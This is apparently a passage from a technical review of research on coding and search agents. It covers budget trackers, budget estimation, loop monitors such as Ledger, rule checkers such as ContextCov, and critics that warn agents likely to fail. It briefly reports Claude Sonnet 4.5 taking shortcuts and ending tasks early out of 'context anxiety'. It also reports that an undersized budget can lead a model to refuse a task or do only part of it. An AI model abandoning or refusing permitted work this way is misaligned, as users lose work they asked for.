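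Liu and colleagues compared an agent given both the counts and the guideline with an agent given neither. They did not test the two separately or use a placebo message, so the guideline's advice on how to search may account for some of the effect.

### Accuracy with budget to spare

In the main comparison, the agents could make up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require persistent searching on the open web, BrowseComp-ZH has 289 similar questions in Chinese, and HLE-Search has 200 difficult academic questions. Each figure is the average of three runs, shown with the spread between runs.

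| Model | Tracker | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 12.6 ± 1.2% | 31.5 ± 1.5% | 20.5 ± 0.5% |
| | Yes | 14.6 ± 1.2% | 32.9 ± 0.5% | 21.8 ± 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 9.7 ± 0.5% | 26.5 ± 0.7% | 14.7 ± 1.1% |
| | Yes | 10.7 ± 0.2% | 28.7 ± 1.7% | 17.3 ± 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 12.2 ± 0.6% | 29.1 ± 1.7% | 20.5 ± 0.5% |
| | Yes | 14.0 ± 0.5% | 31.1 ± 1.2% | 23.0 ± 0.5% |

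The gains are small, averaging 1.9 points, and the spreads overlap in six of the nine comparisons. But results are better with the tracker in all nine. If the tracker made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen only about once in 500 experiments.

On BrowseComp, the plain Gemini 2.5 Pro agent averaged 14 searches and never reached the limit of 100, so the limit itself hardly mattered. After 14 searches, an agent has 86% of its searches left and is still at the top level of the guideline, which recommends several varied queries at a time. For this model, then, the tracker was mostly a repeated reminder that it had enough searches left to search more widely.

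### Where the 31% saving comes from

Liu and colleagues calculate cost as the price of the tokens plus 0.1 cents for each search or page visit. Tokens make up about 85% of the total. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, with the cost per correct answer added.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
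| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

The paper reports that an agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 costs 31% less than a plain agent with a limit of 100 and about the same accuracy. When both have a limit of 10, the tracker raises accuracy by 2.5 points and cost by 31%, from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. A developer who adds the tracker and changes nothing else can therefore expect a larger bill.

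The tracker still looks like a cheap way to get more correct answers. At a limit of 10, adding it costs 64 cents per additional correct answer, compared with about $2.04 for raising the plain agent's limit from 10 to 100.

Chance could easily change that comparison, however. The plain agent doesn't know its limit, so raising the limit from 30 to 100 can affect only the runs that reach 30 calls, which were 9% of the total. For those runs to account for the whole rise in accuracy from 10.5% to 12.6%, the agent would have to answer about 23% of their questions correctly once it could continue. That is nearly twice its overall rate, and those questions were probably harder than average. Some of the rise is therefore probably luck, and the plain agent may not need a limit of 100 to reach its best accuracy.

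At a limit of 10, the tracker increased searches by 8% and page visits by 82%. Opening a page can add as many as 150,000 characters to the input, so the extra visits probably explain most of the extra cost. They may also explain the higher accuracy, since the excerpts in search results often leave out the details needed to check an answer.

### When the limit cuts a run short

Liu and colleagues also tested the tracker on 114 simulated customer-service tasks and on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, this time with one limit covering all tool calls. The table includes every case where they report costs with and without the tracker at the same limit.

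| Task and model | Limit | Accuracy without tracker | Accuracy with tracker | Change in cost per run | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | +31% | +5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | +3% | −11% |
| | 30 | 59.0% | 61.4% | +4% | 0% |
| | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | +5% | −2% |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | +2% | −32% |
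| | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | +8% | −3% |

The tracker raised both accuracy and cost per run in all six cases. Cost per success fell clearly in only two of them, both with tight limits.

The largest gain was on coding tasks with a limit of 50 calls. The plain agent averaged 46 calls, so the limit must have interrupted many of its runs, possibly before it had a finished patch to submit. An agent that knows it has five calls left can stop investigating and submit its best fix. Liu and colleagues don't report how many runs ended without a patch, but raising the plain agent's limit from 50 to 70 calls increased the share of tasks it solved from 36.8% to 63.0%, which fits this explanation.

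Raising the limit may therefore be better than adding the tracker, if the developer can afford it. The plain agent with a limit of 70 solved more tasks than the agent with the tracker and a limit of 50, at the same cost of 34 cents per solved task.

On the customer-service tasks, the tracker reduced the average number of calls from 6.3 to 5.4 when the limit was 10, but increased it from 6.6 to 6.8 when the limit was 50. The agent has a reason to skip less useful calls when few are available, and to check something again before finishing when much of its budget is unused.

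In another test, Liu and colleagues had the harness prolong runs by telling the agent, whenever it tried to answer, that it still had budget and should explore more sources. The plain agent's accuracy on BrowseComp rose at first and then levelled off, while the agent with the tracker kept improving. The running count therefore seems to have helped beyond the instruction to keep going, though the guideline may again have contributed.

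### A larger system built on the counts

BATS, from the same paper, adds planning and checking to Budget Tracker. The agent sorts a question's clues into those that can produce candidate answers and those that can test them, then keeps a checklist of its steps and the calls each one used. When it proposes an answer, a checking step compares the answer with every requirement in the question. The system then accepts the answer, continues or tries a different approach, depending on the result and the remaining budget. It makes new attempts until the budget runs out, and a judge model chooses among the accepted answers.

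With Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, planning and checking raised accuracy from 14.6% to 18.7% when the system stopped at the first accepted answer. Using up the remaining budget on new attempts raised it to 24.6%. The tracker accounted for only 2 of the 12 points gained over the plain agent. The paper's ablations don't include planning and checking without budget counts, so it is unclear how much the counts contributed to the other 10 points.

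The full system made about 100 calls per question and cost $1.10, 11 times as much as the plain agent. Each correct answer cost about $4.50, compared with 79 cents for the plain agent. BATS compares better with another expensive method, which runs the plain agent several times and takes the most common answer. On BrowseComp-ZH, the version of BATS that stops at the first accepted answer reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question. The other method achieved a similar result at more than twice the cost.

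### Whether agents know what they need

Knowing that 20,000 tokens remain is more useful to an agent that can estimate how many the task still needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this ability with five models on four kinds of task:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares;
- questions that take several searches to answer;
- coding tasks from SWE-bench;
- a simulated warehouse business with limits on time, storage and spending.

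Each model first attempted the tasks without having to stay within the test budget. Lin and colleagues then replayed the record of each run up to a given turn, gave the model its token use so far and the limit, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or answer "impossible". They asked this after every turn except the last, or after a sample of turns in the long coding runs. Because the run had already finished, the model's answers could not affect it or add to its cost.

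For runs that succeeded, the score for a range is

score = 1 − (width of the range / amount actually needed),

or zero if the range misses the true amount or is at least as wide as that amount. Suppose an agent went on to use 10,000 more tokens.

| Prediction | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000–11,000 | 0.8 | Correct and narrow |
| 6,000–12,000 | 0.4 | Correct but wide |
| 2,000–13,000 | 0 | Correct but too wide to be useful |
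| 5,000–9,000 | 0 | Too low |
| Impossible | 0 | The run succeeded |

For runs that failed, "impossible" was the correct answer, and Lin and colleagues scored these warnings separately.

The models' ranges often missed the true amount. On coding tasks, the share of ranges that contained it was between 6.5% for Qwen3-235B and 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. The highest share on any task was 50.2%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse simulation. All five models ran with reasoning off or set low, so newer models with more time to reason may do better.

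Models that completed more tasks were only somewhat better at estimating. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation, but they describe the estimation measure in one place as correct ranges and in another as correct predictions of whether a run can finish. Across the 15 combinations of model and task for which they publish success rates, the correlation is about 0.45 on either measure. With so few points, the true value could be near zero or above 0.7, so their individual examples are safer to rely on. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered more of them correctly than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76% against 71%), but its ranges were right less often (23% against 37%).

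For every model on every task, estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they usually began predicting failure only in the last fifth. An agent that receives a correct budget message may therefore still start work it can't finish, because it underestimates what the work will take.

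### Acting on the warnings

Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the first "impossible" warning. A warning is a false alarm if the run would have succeeded if allowed to continue.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs, all tasks | False alarms, all tasks | Tokens saved on failed runs, coding | Failed coding runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
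| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 6.6% of checks | 20% | 12 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 2.2% | 29% | 7 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 3.3% | 45% | 8 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 2.8% | 51% | 12 of 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 4.9% | 7% | 5 of 40 |

Stopping would have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 points overall. Nearly all the false alarms came from the warehouse simulation. On coding tasks, no model raised a false alarm in 512 checks, although each attempted only 64 tasks.

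The savings apply only to failed runs, so total cost falls by a smaller percentage. If failed and successful coding runs use about the same number of tokens, the coding savings come to 4–16% of all tokens. Failed runs may well be longer, which would raise that percentage.

These figures also leave out the cost of asking for an estimate. In the 40-turn example from the first section, a separate question after every turn would make the model reread its whole history each time. Even with caching, this would add about 95 cents to the $1.65 run, far more than stopping early would save. Including a 50-token estimate in the agent's normal response would add only about 8 cents. But writing an estimate might change how the agent works, and Lin and colleagues leave estimates during live runs to future research.

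For some budgets, a simple calculation may predict future use as well as the agent can. In the warehouse simulation, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with one that assumed use would continue at the average rate so far. The models usually predicted storage needs better, but the calculation often predicted spending just as well. A harness can do this calculation with very little compute if it knows roughly how long the run will be.

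### Training agents to estimate

Training improved the warnings more than the ranges. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 794 examples from Sokoban runs. Its accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed within the budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test runs could still succeed within the budget, so always giving the same valid answer would have scored 50%. The low starting score suggests that much of the early improvement came from learning to answer in the required format.

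The share of ranges containing the true amount started at 10.5% and reached 47% after further training with reinforcement learning. Some versions trained only on examples reached 90% or more, but their ranges were too wide to be much use for planning. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed. Two versions learned to answer "impossible" every time, and a third gave single numbers instead of ranges.

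The skill did not transfer well between tasks. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on search questions, or the reverse, kept only 17–36% of their score on the task they were trained for. A developer would probably need training examples from the kind of work the agent will do. Lin and colleagues trained the models only to estimate, so their results don't show whether an agent with better estimates would complete more tasks.

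### Messages about the context limit

Some commercial models are automatically told how much of their context window remains. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, which is 200,000 or one million tokens in Anthropic's current models. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive the total at the start and an update after each tool call, such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". In the June 2026 version of the page, Anthropic wrote that it trains these models to persist until the end of the task.

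Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did the opposite. When Cognition added the model to its coding agent, Devin, in September 2025, it reported that the model managed its context window in unexpected ways. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, which draws on Cognition's account, the model took shortcuts and finished tasks too early as it approached what it took to be the end of its window. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, even though it gave precise numbers. Part of Cognition's solution was to switch on the one-million-token window, which would have moved the apparent limit much further away.

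Kellogg (2025) notes in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* that Cognition also had to rewrite Devin for Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model summarized its work aggressively near the end of its context window.

A model with access to an exact count shouldn't get the number wrong, so either the messages did not reach the model in Devin or the model did not rely on them. In both cases, the harm came from a wrong estimate of the budget, so the episode isn't evidence that a correct count causes a model to finish early.

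Engineers at Anthropic saw agents finish early in a similar way while building a system for long coding projects, and they call this behavior "context anxiety". The usual remedy for a full window is compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a summary so that the agent can continue. This was not enough with Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers had to start a new agent with an empty window and written notes from the previous one, which added tokens and delay. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not finish early, and they removed the restarts.

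These are developers' observations, and none includes a measured effect on accuracy. They do suggest a problem with showing an agent a countdown to its context limit. If the harness compacts the history when the window fills, the run continues past the limit, and an agent that hurries to finish before then skips work it had room to do.

### Budgets that developers choose

Anthropic's newer models no longer receive the automatic count. The October 2026 documentation lists Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models among those without it, and gives no reason for the change. Developers can instead set a token budget for a whole task, and the model receives a running countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes this countdown as advice, since the model can exceed the budget.

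The countdown counts each piece of text only once, so it doesn't measure cost. In the 40-turn example, the first 20 turns would use half of an 80,000-token budget but account for only 38% of the final bill.

A wrong or unrealistic countdown can end a run early. In the June 2026 version of the page, Anthropic warned that a budget far too small for the task can lead the model to refuse it, do only a small part of it or stop partway through. It also described a common mistake in which a developer's program subtracts the tokens used so far but still sends the full history, which makes the countdown fall too fast and the model finish sooner than necessary. Updating the figure by hand on every request also keeps the request from matching the cache. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, then setting the initial budget near the top of that range.

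At that level, few runs would come close to the limit. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Budget Tracker saved little or nothing per success when limits were loose, so a generous task budget may not save much either. Anthropic's documentation reports no measurements of accuracy or cost with and without the countdown.

A developer who needs a firm spending limit has to enforce it outside the model. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a cap in Anthropic's hosted agent service that pauses a session when its cost reaches a set amount. A pause does less damage than the cutoff in the coding experiment because the developer can raise the cap and let the agent finish its patch.

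## Alerting a coding agent to repeated and failed actions

An agent that has an exact count of its remaining budget can still waste all of it on an action that keeps failing. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to edit the same file 183 times without success and stopped only when it reached its spending limit. A harness can detect such repetition with a fixed rule, but telling which repetitions are wasteful is harder.

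### A run as a graph

Liu and colleagues convert each trajectory into a graph. Each distinct action becomes one node, and arrows connect the nodes in the order the agent acted. If the agent repeats an action exactly, the arrow returns to the existing node and forms a loop. A second set of arrows runs from directories to files and from files to blocks of code, showing where in the project the agent was working.

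The software also labels each action as localization (finding the fault), patching or validation. Some labels depend on timing. For example, running a test counts as localization before the first edit and as validation afterwards.

Suppose an agent is working on the calendar program that rejects 29 February.

| Step | Action | Phase | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "February" | Localization | New node |
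| 2 | Open dates.py | Localization | New node |
| 3 | Replace a line in dates.py, misquoting it (fails) | Patching | New node |
| 4 | Try the same replacement again (fails) | Patching | Loop to the same node |
| 5 | Open dates.py | Localization | Loop back to step 2 |
| 6 | Replace the line, quoting it correctly | Patching | New node |

The six steps produce four nodes and two loops. Step 4 was bound to fail because nothing had changed since step 3. Step 5 also repeated an earlier action, but it may have helped the agent quote the line correctly.

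### Patterns in 4,000 runs

Liu and colleagues ran two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four models, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They examined 15% of the graphs by hand, identified nine inefficient patterns, and then searched all 4,000 runs for these patterns automatically.

| Phase | Pattern | Example or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Viewing the same region again | Reopening a file after a failed edit |
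| | Viewing overlapping parts of a file | Lines 2820–2850, then 2827–2850, then 2827–2900 |
| | Moving back up the directories | Entering the wrong directory first |
| | Viewing files without editing them | Reading four neighboring files before finding the right one |
| Patching | Repeatedly failing to edit a file | The 183 attempts |
| | Reverting a successful edit | Tests failed after the edit |
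| | Trying to replace text that is not in the file | A small difference in formatting |
| | Trying to replace text that occurs more than once | Several identical "if" statements |
| | Replacing text with itself | The file stays the same |

An agent normally gets an error message when an edit fails, so the agent that made 183 attempts probably received many error messages. An alert could add only that the same failure had happened before and that the agent should try something else.

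### Alerts during a run

Liu and colleagues built a monitor into SWE-agent that updates the graph after every step. The monitor applies three broad rules instead of searching for the nine patterns.

| Problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the plan | Submitting a patch without testing it | Erase the step and name the phase the agent skipped |
| Loop | Repeating an action or a cycle of actions without progress | Erase the step and tell the agent to "choose one decisive next step" |
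| Too long in one phase | Five steps of navigation without an edit | Keep the step and add a message beginning "You may be stuck" |

Erasing a step removes the agent's reasoning, its action and the result from the history. The experiment therefore tested messages and erased steps together, and had no placebo message.

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor only on tasks where an earlier run had gone wrong in one of these ways. They started with 153 such runs, repeated each task three times without alerts, and kept the 86 in which the problem recurred at least twice. All the reported gains are for those 86.

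| Model | Tasks | Solved without alerts | Solved with alerts | Steps without | Steps with | Runs with loops, with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 | 26.6 | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 | 28.3 | 0% |
| Devstral Small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 | 39.6 | 8.9% |

Without alerts, every run had loops. Departures from the plan also fell with alerts, from 37–74% of runs to 9–18%.

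The gains of 7 to 24 points amount to about ten more solved tasks. These three models made 1,500 runs with SWE-agent in the main study, so ten more solved tasks would raise their overall accuracy by only about 0.7 points. This estimate assumes the alerts would do no harm in the other runs, which the experiment didn't test.

The scoring also favored the alerts. Without alerts, a task counted as solved only if the agent solved it in all two or three reruns where the problem recurred. An agent that solves a task half the time would have at most a 25% chance of meeting that standard, compared with a 50% chance of solving the task in a single run with alerts. This difference alone could explain much of the gain.

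The reduction in steps is more convincing, at least for Devstral Small, whose runs became 60% shorter. Some of the reduction would probably have happened anyway, because the problem did not recur consistently in 67 of the 153 original cases. The monitor itself adds very little cost, since it takes less than 10 milliseconds and makes no model calls. But Liu and colleagues don't report token costs, and the total still includes the model calls that produced the erased steps.

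### Waste or care

Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model in the main study, was not part of the alert experiment. It solved more tasks than the other models but also showed more of the inefficient patterns. It explored more of each project and ran several rounds of tests after writing a patch, while the other models tended to stop sooner. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise reread the most code and solved the most tasks in *ContextBench*.)

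The alert rules could easily raise false alarms for such a model. In SWE-agent, a common pattern in Claude Sonnet 4's successful runs on medium-difficulty tasks begins with six localization steps, so a limit of five would probably interrupt many of those runs. Repeated testing can also be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues checked their sample by hand and judged that none of the suspected inefficiencies in the validation phase were real.

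Run length is also a poor warning sign. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents. Each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones, partly because hard tasks take longer and cause more failures. But when different agents attempted the same task, those that succeeded took more steps on average than those that failed (44.0 against 39.6), which may partly reflect stronger models doing more work.

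An agent's actions are more informative than the number of steps it takes. In one of Mehtiyev and Assunção's examples, two agents took 37 and 36 actions on the same one-line fix. The first made one edit, tested it repeatedly and solved the task. The second introduced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

Even a repeated error is weak evidence that a current agent will fail. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The same error recurred in nine of the ten failed runs, but also in 36 of the 50 successful ones. If each run had triggered an alert at its first repeated error, four out of five alerts would have gone to successful runs.

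Li and colleagues first use a fixed rule to check for repeated errors, frequent errors and unusually long runs. When the rule finds a problem, a model reads a summary of the agent's last 24 actions and judges whether the agent is stuck. If so, the system sends the agent a short message that describes the repetition and suggests a different approach. If the problem returns, the system can end the run.

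In one case, an agent had edited a file 11 times without running a test. After the message, it ran the tests and finished in 31 turns, compared with 42 in a run without the system.

On 277 tasks, each attempted three times, this part of the system reduced cost by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8, after counting the cost of the extra model calls. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet and fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus. The system sent a message in about one task in ten and ended 3–4% of runs, so not all of the saving came from the messages.

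### Recording what the agent already knows

A harness can avoid many false alarms by checking what has changed since the agent last took the same action. For example, rerunning a test after an edit may give a new result, unlike rereading an unedited file.

Ledger, the system in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tracks the agent's actions without any model calls. It records which lines of each file the agent has read, which files it has edited and which commands it has run. It also counts the edits to each file and to the whole project, and stores these counts whenever the agent reads something.

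Suppose an agent reads all of dates.py when the file's counter and the project counter are both zero, then edits forms.py. The counter for dates.py is still zero, so its text has not changed. The project counter is now one, so Ledger no longer lists the earlier reading as definitely current. If the agent then edits dates.py, that file's counter also rises, and the harness will let the agent read it again.

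Ledger uses these records in two ways. First, it adds a short status view to the end of the input before each model call. The view restates the task, lists recently edited files, and shows what the agent has read and whether that content is still current. Each view replaces the last one. Since only the end of the input changes, the rest can still match the cache.

Second, Ledger checks each command before it runs:

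- If the agent tries to reread unchanged text that is still in its input, or repeats a search when nothing has changed, Ledger can skip the command and refer the agent to the earlier result. If the agent tries to read the text again, the command runs.
- If the agent reruns a test without having edited anything, or repeats a command several times in quick succession, the command runs and Ledger adds a note about the repetition.
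- Other commands run normally.

Ledger never blocks a test, because the agent may have a good reason to run it again.

Wang and colleagues tested both parts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Version | Solved | Model calls | Input tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No Ledger | 56.2% | 10,200 | 132M | $23.60 |
| | Status view only | 64.0% | 8,900 | 106M | $16.09 |
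| | Command checks only | 64.2% | 10,800 | 150M | $15.67 |
| | Both | 64.2% | 9,000 | 111M | $16.78 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | No Ledger | 75.8% | 30,200 | 617M | $34.31 |
| | Status view only | 77.0% | 21,300 | 336M | $25.71 |
| | Command checks only | 80.4% | 29,200 | 589M | $30.80 |
| | Both | 81.0% | 20,600 | 289M | $23.39 |

The complete system raised accuracy by 8.0 and 5.2 points and reduced cost by 29% and 32%. With MiniMax M2.5 in OpenAI's Codex, it raised accuracy from 74.8% to 78.2% and reduced cost by 24%.

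The status view, which is purely a signal, reduced cost by 25–32% on its own. Its effect on accuracy is less certain. With MiniMax M2.5, the gain was only 1.2 points. With GPT-5 mini, each part of Ledger produced nearly the whole gain by itself, and combining them added nothing. A baseline that scored low by chance could produce that pattern, although eight points is a lot to attribute to luck alone. Each version ran only once per task, and Wang and colleagues note that results can vary by a few points between runs.

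Avoiding repeated reading accounted for less than half of the saving. With MiniMax M2.5, the complete system eliminated about 2,050 unnecessary rereads and 9,650 model calls. If each reread took one call, avoiding rereads explains only about a fifth of the reduction in calls. In Codex, it explains 7%.

Restating the task in every status view may have kept the agent focused, much as repeating the mandate did for the simulated financial agents in *FinPersona-Bench*. Wang and colleagues did not test a placebo or a status view that left out the task.

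The cost figures for GPT-5 mini also depend on caching. With command checks only, the agent made more calls and read more tokens than it did without Ledger, but it cost a third less to run. A developer using a different provider might not get that saving.

### Agents that ignore the record

A record of past actions helps only if the agent uses it. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that require many tool calls. It counts a repeated call as a loop only if the call returns the same result. The harness summarized older history to save space, and 57% of runs contained a loop.

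In one test, the model was given 300 histories and asked for its next action after each. It repeated its most recent call 3.3% of the time when the history included that call, and 48.8% of the time when the call was removed. But a record of past actions was much less effective over a whole run. When the summaries listed the actions already tried, 52–63% of runs still had loops.

Blocking repeated calls didn't help much either. The model solved 25.3% of tasks with a blocker that returned the earlier result, compared with 25.1% without it, and used slightly more tokens with the blocker. It still tried to repeat a call in 71% of tasks. The model solved 24.3% of tasks when it was prompted to reflect when stuck.

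Chen and colleagues had more success training the model to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the one that had continued it. Loops fell to 6% of runs and token use fell by 47%, but accuracy was still only 25.9%. For this model, removing loops mostly saved tokens and did little to help it solve more tasks. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters gained about seven points from the same training, so loops may do more harm when a model could otherwise solve the task.

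### Checking a project's own rules

An action can also be wrong because it breaks a project's rules. Many projects give agents an instruction file with rules such as "NEVER use npm run compile", but an agent may overlook a rule it read many turns ago. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses language models to turn these rules into small programs that check the agent's work.

Some checks intercept an agent's forbidden commands and return an error that quotes the rule and suggests an alternative. Others examine the code for forbidden patterns or misplaced files. When a rule requires judgment, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

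Sharma tested ContextCov with GPT-5.2 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, another set of bug reports. The projects had no suitable instruction files, so a model wrote them from existing documentation and settings. Every agent received the file for its project. One group received no feedback, a second received comments from a model that reviewed its patches, and a third received messages from ContextCov. The last two groups had up to five rounds of correction.

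With ContextCov, 88.3% of final patches broke none of the rules, compared with 67.0% without feedback and 50.3% with model-written comments. The comparison is biased toward ContextCov because its own checks determined the score. When people reviewed 384 violations those checks had flagged in the projects' existing code, only 83% were real.

ContextCov also raised the share of tasks solved from 53.0% to 57.3%. With model-written comments, the share was 52.3%. The table compares these results with Ledger's, using the recovery and disruption rates from the first section.

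| Intervention | Model | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Net tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | GPT-5 mini | 59 of 219 (27%) | 19 of 281 (7%) | +40 |
| Ledger | MiniMax M2.5 | 38 of 121 (31%) | 12 of 379 (3%) | +26 |
| ContextCov | GPT-5.2 | 22 of 141 (16%) | 9 of 159 (6%) | +13 |
| Model-written comments | GPT-5.2 | 23 of 141 (16%) | 25 of 159 (16%) | −2 |

Ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of the recoveries and disruptions in every row. But ContextCov and the model-written comments had almost the same number of recoveries, so ContextCov did better because it had fewer disruptions. This may be because the agent can fix one specific violation with a small correction, but may respond to a general critique by rewriting code that already works.

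Following the rules was only weakly related to solving the task. Without feedback, agents solved 55% of the tasks where their patch followed all the rules and 49% of those where it didn't. Some of ContextCov's gain may therefore have come from the extra rounds of work.

ContextCov's feedback required an average of 6,300 characters of model input per task, about a third of the 19,500 for model-written comments, and took 28 seconds to produce instead of 134. But the whole run took 422 seconds on average, 29% longer than without feedback. Sharma does not report how many tokens the agents used or what it cost to create the checks, so the effect on total cost is unknown.

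## Warning an agent that it is likely to fail

A fixed check can catch a repeated command or a broken project rule, but only a critic, a second model that watches the run, can notice that an agent has misread the question. If the critic predicts failure early enough, the harness can warn the agent while it still has the budget to try another approach. But in the most detailed experiment so far, intervening usually did more harm than good.

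### A critic with two ways to intervene

At each step, Vasudev and colleagues had their critic estimate the probability that the run would fail. When the estimate rose above 60%, the harness either added a warning that "this action may lead to task failure" or undid the agent's last action and let it try again. A run could have at most 15 actions and three interventions.

They tested both methods with the critic's original probabilities and with calibrated ones, which correct for overconfidence, making four variants. The agents used three open models, Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, on three benchmarks:

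- HotpotQA, 100 questions that each require several facts;
- GAIA, 30 questions for a general assistant that may have to browse the web and use other tools;
- ALFWorld, 202 household tasks in a text simulation, such as cleaning a plate and putting it on a countertop.

The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on HotpotQA and GAIA tasks that it had not seen in training. AUROC is the probability that the critic rates a randomly chosen case that ends in failure as riskier than a randomly chosen case that ends in success. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect critic scores 1.

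AUROC measures only the order of the estimates. A critic that gave every failing run a 95% chance of failure and every successful run a 90% chance would have an AUROC of 1, but with a threshold of 60% it would interrupt every run.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose an experimenter runs N tasks once without the intervention and once with it. Each task then falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
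|---|---|---|
| **Fails without it** | A | C (recoveries) |
| **Succeeds without it** | B (disruptions) | D |

Three rates summarize the table:

- the failure rate without the intervention, p = (A + C)/N;
- the recovery rate, r = C/(A + C);
- the disruption rate, d = B/(B + D).

The intervention adds C successes and removes B, so the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Since C = p·r·N and B = (1 − p)·d·N,

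change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p gives p(r + d) > d, so the intervention helps only if

p > d/(r + d).

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. The table calculates it for two comparisons, both with Qwen-3-8B. Vasudev and colleagues report only rates for the ALFWorld pilot, a 50-task trial before the full experiment, but those rates are consistent with the counts shown if each task was run three times.

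| | HotpotQA, one set of runs | ALFWorld pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs compared | 100 | 150 |
| Recoveries | 7 of 42 failures | 16 of 134 failures |
| Disruptions | 11 of 58 successes | 9 of 16 successes |
| p | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| r | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| d | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Break-even failure rate | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Change in success | −4.0 points | +4.7 points |

For ALFWorld, the break-even rate is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82. With the rounded rates, the formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 points, and the exact counts give 4.7.

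On ALFWorld, the intervention spoiled 56% of the 16 runs that would have succeeded without it and rescued 12% of the 134 that would have failed. It still helped overall because so few runs were succeeding to begin with. It rescued about 16 runs and spoiled about 9. On HotpotQA, the spoiling and rescue rates were almost equal, but the agent had many more successes to lose.

Vasudev and colleagues sometimes mix rates and counts. They write that ALFWorld improved where d/r was below 1, which is true for counts (9/16) but not for rates (0.56/0.12). They also advise against intervening when d/r is above 1. Applied to rates, that advice would have ruled out intervening in the one case where they found a clear gain.

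Their combined counts for HotpotQA and GAIA are harder to explain. Recoveries outnumber disruptions for Qwen (66 to 31) and GLM (58 to 13), which would mean that intervention raised success on these benchmarks, but the main results show success falling or staying level. The success rates are safer evidence than these counts.

### From a small gain to a collapse

The table shows those success rates, averaged over repeated runs, with the range across the four variants.

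| Benchmark | Model | No intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.0% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

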